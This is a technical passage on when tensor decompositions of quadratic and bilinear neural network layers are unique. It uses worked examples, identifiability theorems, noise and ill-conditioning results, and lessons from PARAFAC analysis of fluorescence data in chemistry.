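A sum of squares contains no products of different vectors' activations, so the lack of interaction that both papers point out for eigenvectors holds for every split into squares, including the two we found by completing the square. Only orthogonality distinguishes the eigenvectors, and nothing in the architecture makes hidden units orthogonal. *Polynomial-Time Power-Sum Decomposition of Polynomials* (2022) uses this in a proof: if we add the rank-one matrices aaᵀ and bbᵀ for two random vectors a and b, the orthogonal split of the sum almost surely returns vectors other than a and b.

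Right angles also depend on the coordinates. Suppose the network stores x₂ at half its size, as z = x₂/2, and the next weight matrix makes up for it. The quadratic form is now 5x₁² + 8x₁z + 20z². Its eigenvalues are 21 and 4, with eigenvectors (1, 4) and (4, −1). Written in terms of x₁ and x₂ again, the split is

(21/17)(x₁ + 2x₂)² + (1/17)(8x₁ − x₂)².

The function is the same as before, but the leading term has changed. If x₁ measures how French a text is and x₂ measures how much legal language it contains, the leading term used to respond equally to both and now responds twice as strongly to legal language. Rotating the residual stream would not have had this effect, because rotations preserve right angles. Many models also divide each vector by its length before passing it to a layer, which is a reason to prefer some coordinates to others but not to expect the parts of the computation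 to be orthogonal in them.

The method also fails when eigenvalues repeat. For x₁² + x₂², both eigenvalues are 1, and any two perpendicular vectors can serve as the eigenvectors. A tiny change to the polynomial then determines which ones we get. If we add 0.02x₁², the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we add 0.02x₁x₂ instead, they are (1, 1) and (1, −1), rotated by 45 degrees from the first pair.

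Eigenvectors are still useful for compression. Keeping the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value gives the best k-term approximation to Q, at least when we measure the error in the chosen coordinates. They therefore summarize an output well, but they aren't necessarily the units the layer used to compute it.

When no output direction is given, Pearce and colleagues flatten the tensor into a matrix, with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, and take its SVD. Each term pairs an output direction with a symmetric matrix, which they can split into eigenvectors as before. This adds the assumption that the output directions are orthogonal too.

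### A second output direction

A second output can settle the matter without any assumption about angles. Suppose that the layer with French and legal texts, whose output was x₁² + x₂², also writes 2x₁x₂ in another direction. Then

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²,
2x₁x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)².

No other pair of squares can produce both outputs, so the researcher who reported units for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would now be right, and the one who reported separate units for French and legal text would be wrong.

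*Generic identifiability of pairs of ternary forms* (Beorchia and Galuppi, 2021) recalls the classical result that two general quadratic forms in d variables are combinations of the same d squares of linear forms in exactly one way. The condition is that det(F − tG) has d distinct roots in t, where F and G are the matrices of the two forms. Finding these roots is the eigenvalue problem behind Jennrich's theorem, applied to symmetric slices.

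### Why products differ from squares

A unit that computes p(w·x)² contributes the rank-one term p⊗w⊗w, so the theorems on rank-one terms apply to it directly. A bilinear unit is different, because its symmetrised term has rank two in the inputs. We can write it as two squares,

(w·x)(v·x) = ¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)²,

but both squares write to the same output direction p, so they can mix. For example,

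x₁² − x₂² = (1/16)(5x₁ + 3x₂)² − (1/16)(3x₁ + 5x₂)².

The product (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) is unique here, although the squares are not. Rewriting a bilinear layer with squares therefore adds an ambiguity that the layer's own units may not have.

The theorems on block terms avoid this problem because they treat each bilinear unit as a vector p combined with a symmetric matrix of rank two. The block version of Jennrich's theorem requires, among other conditions, that all the w and v vectors together are linearly independent, so with d inputs it covers at most d/2 units. Factoring each block's quadratic form then gives w and v.

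### Networks with power activations

Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, study networks in which each hidden unit raises a weighted sum of its inputs to a power r. Take a network with d₀ inputs, one hidden layer of d₁ units and d₂ outputs, where d₀ and d₁ are at least two. They prove that for almost all weights, the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling the units if

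r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₂, d₁)) / (min(d₁, d₀) − 1).

This follows from Kruskal's theorem for a tensor with r + 1 modes, r of which have the same vectors. For a particular network, the k-ranks of the output and input weights can replace the two minimums. With three inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the right side is (4 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 2, so squares are enough. With one output, the right side is always greater than 2, so squares don't meet the condition. This is expected, since a single quadratic form can be split in more than one way. Cubes are enough for one output if there are no more hidden units than inputs.

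The k-rank version can never prove uniqueness for a bilinear layer rewritten with squares. Each output direction then occurs twice, so the output weights have k-rank one. With m bilinear units and r = 2, the condition requires an input k-rank above 2m, but there are only 2m input vectors.

Usevich and colleagues also show that a network isn't unique if it could compute its function with one unit fewer, because the spare unit could then have zero input weights and any output weights. So a unique network can't have a unit with no effect on the next layer or two units with parallel input weights. More generally, the activations of a layer's units must be linearly independent as polynomials. If the activation is squaring, this limits the width to d₀(d₀ + 1)/2, the number of different products xᵢxⱼ.

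One can treat biases as weights on an extra input that always equals one, and apply the condition with one more input and one more hidden unit.

### From two layers to many

For deep networks, Usevich and colleagues prove a weaker property, finite identifiability, which means that for almost all weights, only finitely many other choices of weights give the same function, not counting reordering and rescaling. Their theorem reduces the question to blocks with a single hidden layer. Each block consists of one hidden layer of the network and the layer after it, with as many inputs as the smallest width anywhere before that hidden layer. If every such block is finitely identifiable, so is the whole network.

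The proof adds one layer at a time. Like the earlier arguments about dimension, it requires only one set of weights at which the matrix of derivatives has the largest possible rank.

The theorem implies that networks with squaring activations are finitely identifiable if their layers never get wider, every hidden layer has at least two units, and there are at least two outputs. If a network narrows to a bottleneck and then widens again, the width of the bottleneck limits how wide the later hidden layers can be for the theorem to apply. With squaring activations and a bottleneck of 10 units, the theorem covers later hidden layers of up to 18 units each.

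Even a deep network with squared activations needs at least two outputs for uniqueness. *Polynomial-Time Power-Sum Decomposition of Polynomials* proves that, for two random quadratic forms, there is almost surely another pair whose squares have the same sum. In a network, we can produce the other pair by rotating the weights that feed the last hidden layer.

Finitely many alternatives may still be too many for a mechanistic claim. Usevich and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two outputs,

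(x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)².

Two networks can compute the same function with different first layers, even when each block is unique by itself. For example, one network squares x₁ and x₂ in its first layer, then squares the sum and difference of the results to output (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². Another network squares x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ in its first layer, combines the results into x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, and squares these. The first square is the first output, and subtracting the second square from it gives the second output. The weights in this example are special, and Usevich and colleagues conjecture that almost all weights in the setting of their theorem are unique.

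Massarenti and Mella prove full uniqueness for almost all weights in networks with at least two outputs, but only when each hidden layer of width n uses a power of at least 2n − 1. A layer of 2,048 units would need a power of at least 4,095.

Neither theorem carries over directly to the MLPs of a transformer. Each MLP projects its hidden units down to the residual stream before the next MLP uses them. The matrix from one hidden layer to the next therefore has low rank, which puts it among the exceptions the theorems don't cover. The networks in these theorems also have no residual connections.

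### Realistic widths

For one layer of squared units with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the condition of Usevich and colleagues becomes 2d₁ − 512 ≤ 1,022, so it covers at most 767 hidden units. Transformers commonly have four times as many hidden units as residual stream dimensions, which would be 2,048 here.

Counting parameters gives a limit far above 767 units. The symmetrised tensor has 512 × 131,328 = 67,239,936 free entries. A squared unit has 1,023 parameters, after we subtract one for rescaling, so up to 65,728 squared units have no more parameters in total than the tensor has free entries. A bilinear unit has 1,534 parameters, which gives a limit of 43,833 units. At a width of 2,048, the total number of parameters is about 3 percent of the number of free entries for squared units and about 5 percent for bilinear units.

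Counting alone doesn't prove uniqueness, but several theorems prove it nearly up to the counting limit. *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2014) modestly raises the proven limit, to 991 squared units. That limit rises to 130,816 if the layer has at least as many outputs as hidden units, but a layer that writes 2,048 units into 512 dimensions has too few outputs to qualify.

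Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023), in *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties*, close most of the gap. The small changes we can make to a bilinear unit span a space of 1,534 dimensions. As long as the spaces of different units are independent, no continuous family of alternatives passes through the weights. Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti prove that if we add random units one at a time, then once a new unit's space overlaps with the earlier ones, the overlap grows with every further unit until the spaces fill the whole tensor space. The overlap can't exceed 1,534 dimensions, so the spaces fill the tensor space within 1,534 units of the first overlap. Since filling it takes at least 43,834 units, there is no overlap until we have added about 42,300.

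A theorem by Massarenti and Mella then turns this statement about dimensions into one about uniqueness. It also requires that the space of small changes to a unit determine that unit up to finitely many choices. Bilinear units satisfy this if there are at least two outputs. Changes to p keep the product (w·x)(v·x) and can write to any output direction, whereas changes to w and v still write to p, so the space determines both the product and p. With one output, the space depends only on the plane that w and v span, so the condition fails.

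Almost all layers with up to 42,298 bilinear units are unique, a limit well above 2,048. Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti don't discuss bilinear layers, so this figure is a deduction from their general theorem. They do state a formula for squared units, which gives a limit of 64,704. Both results are for complex weights, but they extend to real weights because real weights can't all lie in the exceptional set that the complex theorem leaves out.

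Uniqueness results for squared units come even closer to the limit. *Secant varieties of Segre-Veronese varieties ℙᵐ×ℙⁿ embedded by O(1,2) are non-defective* (Doležálek and Ken, 2025) reports a theorem by Hirotachi Abo that rules out unexpected families whenever the numbers of inputs and outputs are equal. Together with Massarenti and Mella's theorem, it gives uniqueness for up to 65,727 units, one fewer than counting allows.

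The table gives the largest number of hidden units that each result covers for a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs. For bilinear units, the first two rows use the block versions of the theorems.

| Result | Squared units | Bilinear units |
|---|---|---|
| Jennrich | 512 | 256 |
| Kruskal | 767 | 510 |
| Domanov and De Lathauwer | 991 | – |
| Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti | 64,704 | 42,298 |
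| Abo, with Massarenti and Mella | 65,727 | – |
| Limit from counting | 65,728 | 43,833 |

### Trained layers may be exceptions

Only the first two rows of the table give conditions on k-ranks or independence that one could in principle check for given weights. The large numbers hold only for almost all weights.

Bilinear layers have one kind of exception that training could plausibly produce. Suppose two units share an input direction, with one writing x₁x₂ to p₁ and the other writing x₁x₃ to p₂. Then

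p₁x₁x₂ + p₂x₁x₃ = p₁x₁(x₂ + x₃) + (p₂ − p₁)x₁x₃.

The right-hand side is another pair of bilinear units with the same output. This would happen whenever a layer uses one feature to switch several others on and off, which is a natural use of multiplication. We could still say that x₁ is the switch, but not which feature each unit passes on. Squared units don't have this problem, because each has only one input direction.

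Exact cases of this kind are easy to look for. In a layer with 2,048 bilinear units, the search compares about 8.4 million pairs of input directions and about 2.1 million pairs of output directions. If either comparison finds a parallel pair from two different units, the split isn't unique. Finding none doesn't prove that the split is unique, and none of these theorems offers a practical test that would certify a particular trained layer of this size.

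## How noise and inexact fits weaken uniqueness

The uniqueness theorems apply to splits that reproduce a tensor exactly, but researchers often have only an approximate fit. They may use fewer terms than a layer has hidden units so that there are fewer parts to interpret. They may also estimate the tensor from a sample, as Janzamin and colleagues do when they count how often three words occur together. Even when only one split is exact, very different splits can fit almost as well.

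Suppose that the layer with French and legal texts has two hidden units, which write x₁² along p₁ and x₂² along p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are unit vectors one degree apart. Because p₁ and p₂ aren't parallel, the split is unique by Kruskal's theorem. A second pair of units could compute ½(x₁+x₂)² and ½(x₁−x₂)² and write both along the average of p₁ and p₂. The resulting tensor differs from the original by only 0.9 percent of the original's size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Anyone who accepts errors of up to 1 percent could report either pair.

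### Two terms that approach a tensor of rank three

Approximate fits can also go wrong in a way that has no counterpart for matrices. Let a and x be perpendicular unit vectors, write a⊗³ for a⊗a⊗a, and consider

W = x⊗a⊗a + a⊗x⊗a + a⊗a⊗x.

This tensor has rank three. With a = (1, 0) and x = (0, 1), the slices of W are T₁, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and T₂, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The matrix T₂T₁⁻¹ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and all its eigenvectors are multiples of (1, 0). If W could be split into two terms, this matrix would have two independent eigenvectors, so W needs three terms.

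But sums of two terms can come as close to W as we like. If we multiply out

n[(a + x/n)⊗³ − a⊗³],

the two copies of a⊗³ cancel, which leaves

W + (1/n)(x⊗x⊗a + x⊗a⊗x + a⊗x⊗x) + (1/n²) x⊗x⊗x.

As n grows, the extra terms vanish and the two terms we started with become larger and more nearly opposite, even though the size of W is only 1.7.

| n | Approximate size of each term | Angle between a + x/n and a | Error relative to W |
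|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.7° | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.57° | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.057° | 0.1% |

The border rank of a tensor is the smallest number of terms whose sums can approximate it arbitrarily closely. W has rank three and border rank two, so for every sum of two terms there is a closer one, and no best two-term approximation exists. De Silva and Lim (2008), in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, use this example to show that the usual fitting problem may have no solution.

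They also prove that whenever sums of R terms approach a tensor of higher rank, at least two of the terms must grow without bound. If all the terms stayed bounded, some subsequence of them would converge, and the limits would split the tensor into R terms, which its rank rules out. One term can't grow without bound alone, because the others couldn't cancel it. A matrix, by contrast, always has a best rank-R approximation, because the SVD writes it as a sum of perpendicular terms, which can't cancel.

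### How common the problem is

De Silva and Lim prove that no 2×2×2 tensor of rank three has a best two-term approximation. These tensors make up a set of positive volume, so the problem isn't limited to a few special cases. Among larger third-order tensors, those without a best two-term approximation also make up a set of positive volume. Measuring the error with a different norm doesn't remove the problem.

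A small amount of noise can turn a tensor with a unique two-term split into one with no best two-term fit. Suppose a tensor has two 2×2 slices, where T₁ is the identity matrix and T₂ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1.02. This tensor splits uniquely into two terms, with third-mode vectors (1, 1) and (1, 1.02). If measurement errors add 0.02 to one off-diagonal entry of T₂ and subtract 0.02 from the other, the eigenvalues of T₂T₁⁻¹ become complex. The measured tensor then has rank three over the real numbers, and no best two-term fit exists.

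A computer program will still return an answer because it stops when the improvements become too small. The answer typically contains large terms that nearly cancel, and their size depends on when the program stopped. Psychometricians and chemists noticed these diverging terms in fitted models, and de Silva and Lim cite examples in which up to five terms diverge together.

Diverging components can mislead anyone who interprets the terms one at a time. In the example with n = 100, deleting either term increases the tensor's size from 1.7 to 100. Both terms would look extremely important in an ablation experiment, although their size reflects only how long the program ran.

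Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz's guarantee against arbitrarily close fits with too few terms may not help with noisy measurements. Noise usually raises a tensor's rank, so a measured tensor may not meet Kruskal's condition even if the true tensor does.

### A version of Kruskal's theorem that tolerates noise

*Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) extends Kruskal's theorem to approximate fits. Under ordinary k-rank, two vectors count as independent even if they are almost parallel. The paper's robust k-rank is the largest k such that every k of the vectors form a matrix whose smallest singular value is at least 1/τ, for a chosen τ. Two unit vectors one degree apart have a smallest singular value of about 0.012, so their robust k-rank is two only if τ is at least about 81.

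Suppose that T has a split into R terms whose vectors have bounded length, and that the three robust k-ranks add up to at least 2R + 2. Take any other split that

- has at most R terms,
- also has vectors of bounded length,
- adds up to a tensor within a distance ε of T.

Let ε be the distance between the tensor T and the fitted tensor. If ε is small enough, the vectors in their two splits agree to within a small error ε′, apart from reordering and rescaling. Both noise and misfit contribute to ε. If a measured tensor is within 0.01 of T and the fit is within 0.02 of the measured tensor, ε is at most 0.03.

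Adding error terms to Kruskal's proof would multiply the error by about τn at each step of his induction. With τ = 10 and n = 50, ten steps would multiply it by about 10²⁷. Bhaskara and colleagues' proof avoids this accumulation, so the ratio of ε′ to ε grows only polynomially with the number of terms, the dimensions, τ and the length bounds. Even so, the ratio includes a factor of R⁶, which is 10¹² for 100 terms. The theorem shows that recovery doesn't require exponentially precise data, but it doesn't give useful error bars for a fit of that size.

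The theorem doesn't cover rival splits with more than R terms or with terms that grow without bound, which matters in practice.

### Condition numbers

The condition number of a CP decomposition measures how sensitive its terms are to small errors in the tensor. It is the largest possible ratio of the change in the terms to the change in the tensor, for very small changes that keep the rank the same (Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven, 2019, *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite*). With a condition number of 81, an error of 0.001 in the tensor can change the terms by about 0.081.

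Nearly parallel vectors raise the condition number. Consider

T = a₁⊗b₁⊗c₁ + a₂⊗b₂⊗c₂,

where all the vectors have length one, a₁ is perpendicular to a₂, and b₁ is perpendicular to b₂. If we replace a₁ by a₁ + εa₂ and b₂ by b₂ − εb₁, the tensor changes by

ε a₂⊗b₁⊗(c₁ − c₂).

Each term has changed by ε, but the tensor by only ε times the length of c₁ − c₂. No other small change in this example alters the terms more relative to the tensor, so the condition number is √2 divided by that length. It is 1 when c₁ and c₂ are perpendicular, about 8 when they are ten degrees apart and 81 when they are one degree apart. It grows without limit as the angle shrinks to zero, where the two terms share a vector and the split is no longer unique.

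Beltrán and colleagues prove that for random tensors of rank two, the average condition number is infinite. Under a mild additional assumption, the same is true for most higher ranks. Rare but extreme cases can make the average infinite, so a typical tensor may still have a moderate condition number, but we can't ignore those cases.

The result depends on drawing the tensor at random from all tensors of the given rank. If we draw the vectors at random and add up the terms, the average is probably finite. Researchers often test decomposition algorithms on tensors built in this second way, and Beltrán and colleagues warn that such tests favour easy cases. A method that recovers randomly generated parts may therefore do worse on a real tensor.

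The directions of the terms in a decomposition can be more stable than their sizes. For random tensors of rank two, the average condition number is finite if we compute only the direction of each term and not its size. This suggests that claims about which directions occur are often safer than claims about how strongly each contributes. The example with c₁ and c₂ is an exception, because there the directions change.

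For a Tucker decomposition with perpendicular vectors in each mode, *Which variables of a numerical problem cause ill-conditioning?* (2025) gives a separate condition number for each mode's set of vectors. The whole decomposition is as sensitive as its most sensitive set, so the data may determine some sets well even when the overall condition number is high.

Like the tests for local uniqueness, a low condition number doesn't rule out distant rivals.

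### Too few terms

The best k-term fit to a matrix is the first k terms of its full SVD. If we stop early, we miss some parts, but the ones we have are still correct. Bhaskara and colleagues point out that this isn't true of tensors, where the best one-term fit may not appear in the best two-term fit.

For example, let T = a₁⊗³ + a₂⊗³, where a₁ and a₂ are unit vectors 60 degrees apart. The split into these two terms is unique. If we fit only one term, the best choice points halfway between a₁ and a₂ and accounts for 75 percent of the squared size of T. A term along a₁ would account for only 56 percent. If a₁ stands for French and a₂ for legal language, the best one-term fit would suggest a single part for French legal text, which isn't one of T's two parts.

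Using too few terms can also make components diverge, as happens with W. Adding a third term to the fit of W would remove the need for two huge terms that cancel.

### Too many terms

With one term too many, the split is never unique, even without noise. We can write any term a⊗b⊗c as

a⊗b⊗d + a⊗b⊗(c − d)

for any vector d. A single part can therefore appear as two, and the vector d that separates them is arbitrary. We could also leave the original terms alone and use the extra one to fit noise.

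The results of Lovitz and Petrov on splits with too many terms don't cover approximate fits.

We can't use the fitting error to decide when to stop adding terms, because another term can always reduce it until the fit reproduces the data exactly, including the noise. An inexact fit gets at least one entry of the tensor wrong, and adding a rank-one term that corrects only that entry reduces the error. De Silva and Lim use this observation in a proof. Choosing the number of terms requires other evidence, such as the diagnostics chemists have developed.

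### Fits that stop at the wrong answer

Even when a best fit exists and is unique, a program may not find it. The most common method, alternating least squares, fixes the vectors of all modes but one, finds the best vectors for the remaining mode, and then moves on to the next. The error never rises, but the process can stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit, although a better one exists elsewhere.

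Suppose we fit one term to T = 2e₁⊗³ + e₂⊗³, where e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). The best fit is 2e₁⊗³, which leaves an error of 1. If we start with the vector (0.2, 1) in the second and third modes, the first update gives a multiple of (0.08, 1) in the first mode. Further updates converge to e₂⊗³, which leaves an error of 2. For the matrix 2e₁⊗e₁ + e₂⊗e₂, the same starting point leads to the best fit, because e₂⊗e₂ isn't a local optimum there.

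If two runs return different parts, the split may still be unique, because one run may have stopped too early. We also need to compare the runs' errors. Different parts with almost equal errors are better evidence that the data don't determine the split.

Algorithms with guarantees don't yet solve this problem. Bhargava and colleagues assume an exact tensor and exact arithmetic. Bhaskara and colleagues give an algorithm that works with noise. If there is a fit with bounded vectors and an error of at most ε, the algorithm finds a fit with an error of at most 5ε, but its running time grows exponentially with R².

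### Constraints that restore a best fit

We can guarantee that a best fit exists by preventing large terms from cancelling, but every way of doing this has a price.

The simplest constraint is a limit on the size of the terms. This stops them from growing without bound, so a best fit exists within the limit. For a tensor like W, however, raising the limit gives a closer fit with larger terms, so the sizes of the terms depend on the limit the researcher chose.

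Requiring every entry of every vector to be nonnegative also prevents cancellation. De Silva and Lim report that a nonnegative tensor always has a best approximation of this kind. The constraint is natural for chemical concentrations or light intensities, which can't be negative. It fits a network's weights poorly, because one unit often subtracts what another adds.

Requiring the vectors in even one mode to be perpendicular also works, because the terms are then perpendicular too and can't cancel. But an n×n×n tensor can then have at most n terms, and the true parts may not be perpendicular. Bhaskara and colleagues note that one can sometimes transform the vectors to make them perpendicular first, which is called whitening. Whitening requires the original vectors to be linearly independent, which again limits the number of terms to n. It also requires a matrix built from the same vectors,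 which isn't always available.

One can also change the kind of decomposition. A best Tucker approximation with a core of fixed size always exists, but it determines only subspaces. De Silva and Lim instead propose accepting limits such as W as answers. For fits with two terms, they prove that every limit of higher rank has the same form as W, possibly with different vectors in each mode, so a program can search for such limits directly. The resulting answer is stable in size, but its three terms share vectors, so it no longer describes two separate parts. De Silva and Lim leave open how to describe such limits in general for fits with more terms.

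## What chemistry and signal processing found when the true parts were known

Psychologists wanted unique factors long before Kruskal proved his theorem. Factor analysis explains a matrix of test scores by a few underlying abilities, but a single matrix doesn't determine those abilities, as the example with verbal and quantitative ability showed. In 1944 Raymond Cattell proposed a solution he called parallel proportional profiles. If the same factors underlie two data sets, but the influence of each factor changes by a different proportion from one to the other, only one set of factors fits both. This is how the second matrix of scores in the earlier example determined the abilities.

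In 1970 Richard Harshman generalised this idea into PARAFAC, and J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang independently developed the same model. In their 1994 paper *PARAFAC*, Harshman and Lundy warn that uniqueness isn't informative by itself. Principal component analysis, for example, gets unique factors only by forcing them to be at right angles, as the SVD does. Harshman and Lundy trust unique factors more if the conditions that make them unique are plausible for the data, if those conditions can be tested against the data, and if the result has no other plausible explanation.

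They tried the method on an experiment by Elizabeth Hampson and Doreen Kimura, who had filmed 24 right-handed students arranging blocks in verbal tasks, such as crosswords, and in spatial tasks. For each student and task, Hampson counted 19 types of movement by each hand. PARAFAC found one component for active movements of the right hand and another for active movements of the left. The left-hand component had weights of about 0.6 on the verbal tasks and between 1.0 and 1.8 on the spatial ones. This is what one would expect if spatial tasks engage the right half of the brain, which controls the left hand.

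The students also had individual habits, such as sliding blocks instead of lifting them. These don't fit the model, because one student's movements aren't a scaled copy of another's. When Harshman and Lundy first subtracted each student's average over the tasks, the habits dominated the result, so they went back to the raw counts. That choice was reasonable, but a different one would have given different components. The components also couldn't be checked against an exact answer, because the experimenters knew only which influence they had varied. Chemists can know the exact answer by weighing out the ingredients of a mixture.

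### Why fluorescence gives rank-one terms

A fluorescent molecule absorbs light, loses some of the energy, and emits the rest as light of a longer wavelength. A chemist illuminates a sample at one excitation wavelength after another and records how much light it emits at each emission wavelength. This gives a matrix for each sample, and stacking the matrices from several samples gives a third-order tensor.

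In a dilute solution, a single compound contributes aᵢbⱼcₖ to the tensor entry for sample i, excitation wavelength j and emission wavelength k. Here aᵢ is the compound's concentration, bⱼ is how strongly it absorbs light at wavelength j, and cₖ is how much it emits at wavelength k. The emitted light is proportional to the concentration at every pair of wavelengths. *Blind Multilinear Identification* (2012) derives this dependence from Beer's law, which is approximately linear for dilute samples. The excitation wavelength affects how many molecules absorb light, but not the shape of the emission spectrum. Each compound is therefore a rank-one term. If the compounds don't interact, their light adds up, and the rank of the tensor is the number of compounds.

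For three compounds, Kruskal's condition requires the k-ranks to add up to at least 8 out of a possible 9. The condition holds, for instance, when the three concentration profiles are linearly independent, the three excitation spectra are linearly independent, and no two emission spectra have the same shape.

### Mixtures with known ingredients

The best-known test uses data from Rasmus Bro, a chemist at the University of Copenhagen. R Documentation's *Amino acids fluorescence data* describes five laboratory samples with different amounts of three amino acids, tyrosine, tryptophan and phenylalanine. The instrument measured each sample at 61 excitation and 201 emission wavelengths, so the tensor has 61,305 entries. A model with three rank-one terms has only 795 free parameters.

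*Nonnegative Canonical Tensor Decomposition with Linear Constraints* (2019) fits three nonnegative terms to these data without using any information about the spectra of the pure compounds. Each term corresponds to one amino acid and gives its two spectra and its concentrations in the five samples. *Supervised multiway factorization* (Lock and Li, 2016) also finds that each component follows one amino acid, but its method takes the true concentrations as an input, so it is a weaker test of whether the data alone determine the parts.

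Choosing too many components spoiled the result. *Probabilistic PARAFAC2* (2018) applied a more flexible relative of PARAFAC to the same data. This model recovered the amino acids with three components, but with more, the standard fitting method gave noisy profiles that no longer matched them. A probabilistic version still recovered them with up to six components when it assumed the same noise level throughout, but only with up to four when the noise level could vary.

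Another data set has 27 mixtures of four compounds, and chemists measured the spectrum of each pure compound. *Robust Low-rank Tensor Decomposition with the L2 Criterion* (2022) compares these spectra with the ones several algorithms recovered. Some algorithms gave spectra closer to the pure ones than others did, even though all were used to find the same four parts in the same data. This visual comparison supports naming the components after the compounds, but it doesn't provide an expected error for a new mixture.

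### Measuring one compound among unknown ones

PARAFAC can measure a compound even when the sample also contains unidentified substances. Suppose a reference sample contains one unit of the compound and nothing else, and its matrix T₁ has rows (2, 1) and (4, 2). A second sample contains x units of the compound and an unknown substance, and its matrix T₂ has rows (7, 6) and (13, 9).

Dividing the entries of T₂ by those of T₁ gives four estimates of x: 3.5, 6, 3.25 and 4.5. All are too high, because the unknown substance adds light at every pair of wavelengths. If we subtract the right multiple of T₁ from T₂, only the unknown substance remains, and its matrix has rank one, so its determinant is zero. The determinant of T₂ − xT₁ is 5x − 15, so x must be 3. The remainder has rows (1, 3) and (1, 3), and this is the contribution of the unknown substance.

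The method fails if both substances have the same excitation spectrum or the same emission spectrum. T₂ − xT₁ then has rank at most one for every x, so there is no way to tell which value is right.

Chemists call this ability the second-order advantage. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Simultaneous determination of aromatic amino acids in different systems using three-way calibration*, used it to measure the same three amino acids in human plasma and cell culture, despite interference from three unknown substances. A claim about one part can therefore be correct even if we can't identify the other parts. The model still needs enough terms to account for those parts, or their light ends up in the terms we care about.

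### Where the chemistry departs from the model

*Joint Tensor Factorization and Outlying Slab Suppression with Applications* (2015) calls fluorescence a very successful application of PARAFAC, but adds that anomalous samples are frequent. Murphy, Stedmon and colleagues explain the main causes of problems in *Fluorescence spectroscopy and multi-way techniques. PARAFAC* (2013).

One problem is light that the sample scatters without absorbing. Most of this light keeps its wavelength, so it forms a diagonal band in the sample's matrix, usually much brighter than the fluorescence. A diagonal matrix with 60 nonzero entries has rank 60, so a few rank-one terms can't describe the band. Chemists delete the affected entries or fill them in from neighbouring ones, but filling them in can broaden narrow peaks such as tryptophan's.

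Concentrated samples cause a different problem, the inner filter effect. The sample absorbs some of the incoming light before it reaches the centre, and some of the emitted light before it reaches the detector. Adding more of a compound can therefore even reduce the signal. The loss also depends on wavelength, so a compound's emission spectrum appears to change with the excitation wavelength. Murphy and colleagues cite a survey of 554 Swedish lakes in which more than 97 percent needed a correction for this effect at 250 nanometres.

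Molecules can also influence one another. In quenching, for example, an excited molecule loses its energy to its surroundings instead of emitting light. Chemical reactions and changes in acidity can alter a compound's spectrum from one sample to the next, so that the compound no longer contributes a single rank-one term. *Sequential acquisition of fluorescence signals with changing fluorophore concentrations* (2025) deals with a related case, in which concentrations change while the instrument scans.

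Even when the model holds exactly, the samples may not vary enough. If someone prepares all the samples by diluting one mixture, the concentrations of all its compounds rise and fall together, and only the sum of their contributions is unique. Dividing each sample's matrix by its overall size can help when dilution hides smaller differences in composition, but not when the composition is the same in every sample. Harshman and Lundy point out that the outcome is worse if a second mode also fails to distinguish two components. The components then merge into one term, and rerunning the program would not reveal that there were two.

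All these problems occur together in water from lakes, rivers and the sea, which contains a large and unknown number of fluorescent compounds. Two-thirds of the studies of natural organic matter published between 2003 and 2010 found fewer than seven components, though the water presumably contains many more compounds. Some models have components that combine protein-like and humic-like material (humic substances come from decayed plants), while others show signs of too many components. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the chemical meaning of such components isn't completely clear. Researchers also can't compare the components' amounts, because compounds differ in how efficiently they turn absorbed light into fluorescence, so a brighter component may be less concentrated.

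Chemists use PARAFAC most often to study the fluorescence of natural organic matter. Murphy and colleagues counted 238 papers from 2011 and 2012 that used the method mainly to interpret data. More than 70 percent analysed fluorescence, and more than 70 percent of those studied natural organic matter. So about half of the papers applied the method in a field where nobody knows the true parts, although the best evidence for it comes from mixtures made in a laboratory.

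### Checks and what they miss

When chemists don't know the true components, they can check a PARAFAC model with core consistency, which tests whether the data support matching the vectors one to one. We keep the fitted vectors and compute the Tucker core that best fits the data. If the PARAFAC model is right, this core has ones in the entries that combine vectors from the same component and zeros everywhere else. To get the consistency, we add up the squared differences from this ideal core, divide by the number of components, and subtract the result from 100 percent. For example, a two-component core that matches the ideal except for 0.5 in place of two of the zeros has a consistency of 75 percent.

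According to Eigenvector's software documentation for *corcondia*, core consistency values well below 70 to 90 percent suggest too many components or a wrong model. The usual advice is to add components until the value drops. Bro and Kiers (2003) found this effective on many kinds of data, but also used simulated data to show that the theory behind it is incomplete.

A model with one component always has a core consistency of 100 percent, so a high value can't show that a model has enough components. Low values can mislead too. For natural waters, Murphy and colleagues report that models with high core consistency tend to have only two to four components, often with odd spectra. Models with at least five components often have low or even negative values, despite strong signs that they capture real chemistry.

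Residuals, the differences between the data and the model, should look like random noise. A peak next to a trough in the residuals often means that the model has used two badly fitting components to represent one peak. But residuals can't show whether a split is unique, because equally good splits add up to the same tensor and leave the same residuals.

Repeated runs can reveal whether there is more than one solution. Harshman and Lundy recommend six random starting points. If all six lead to the same solution, they estimate a less than 5 percent chance that the runs missed another one that random starts would reach at least as often. The runs could still miss a better-fitting solution that is harder to reach. The choice of program also matters. On difficult test data, Hopke and colleagues (1998) found that the fastest program they tried solved only half of the problems.

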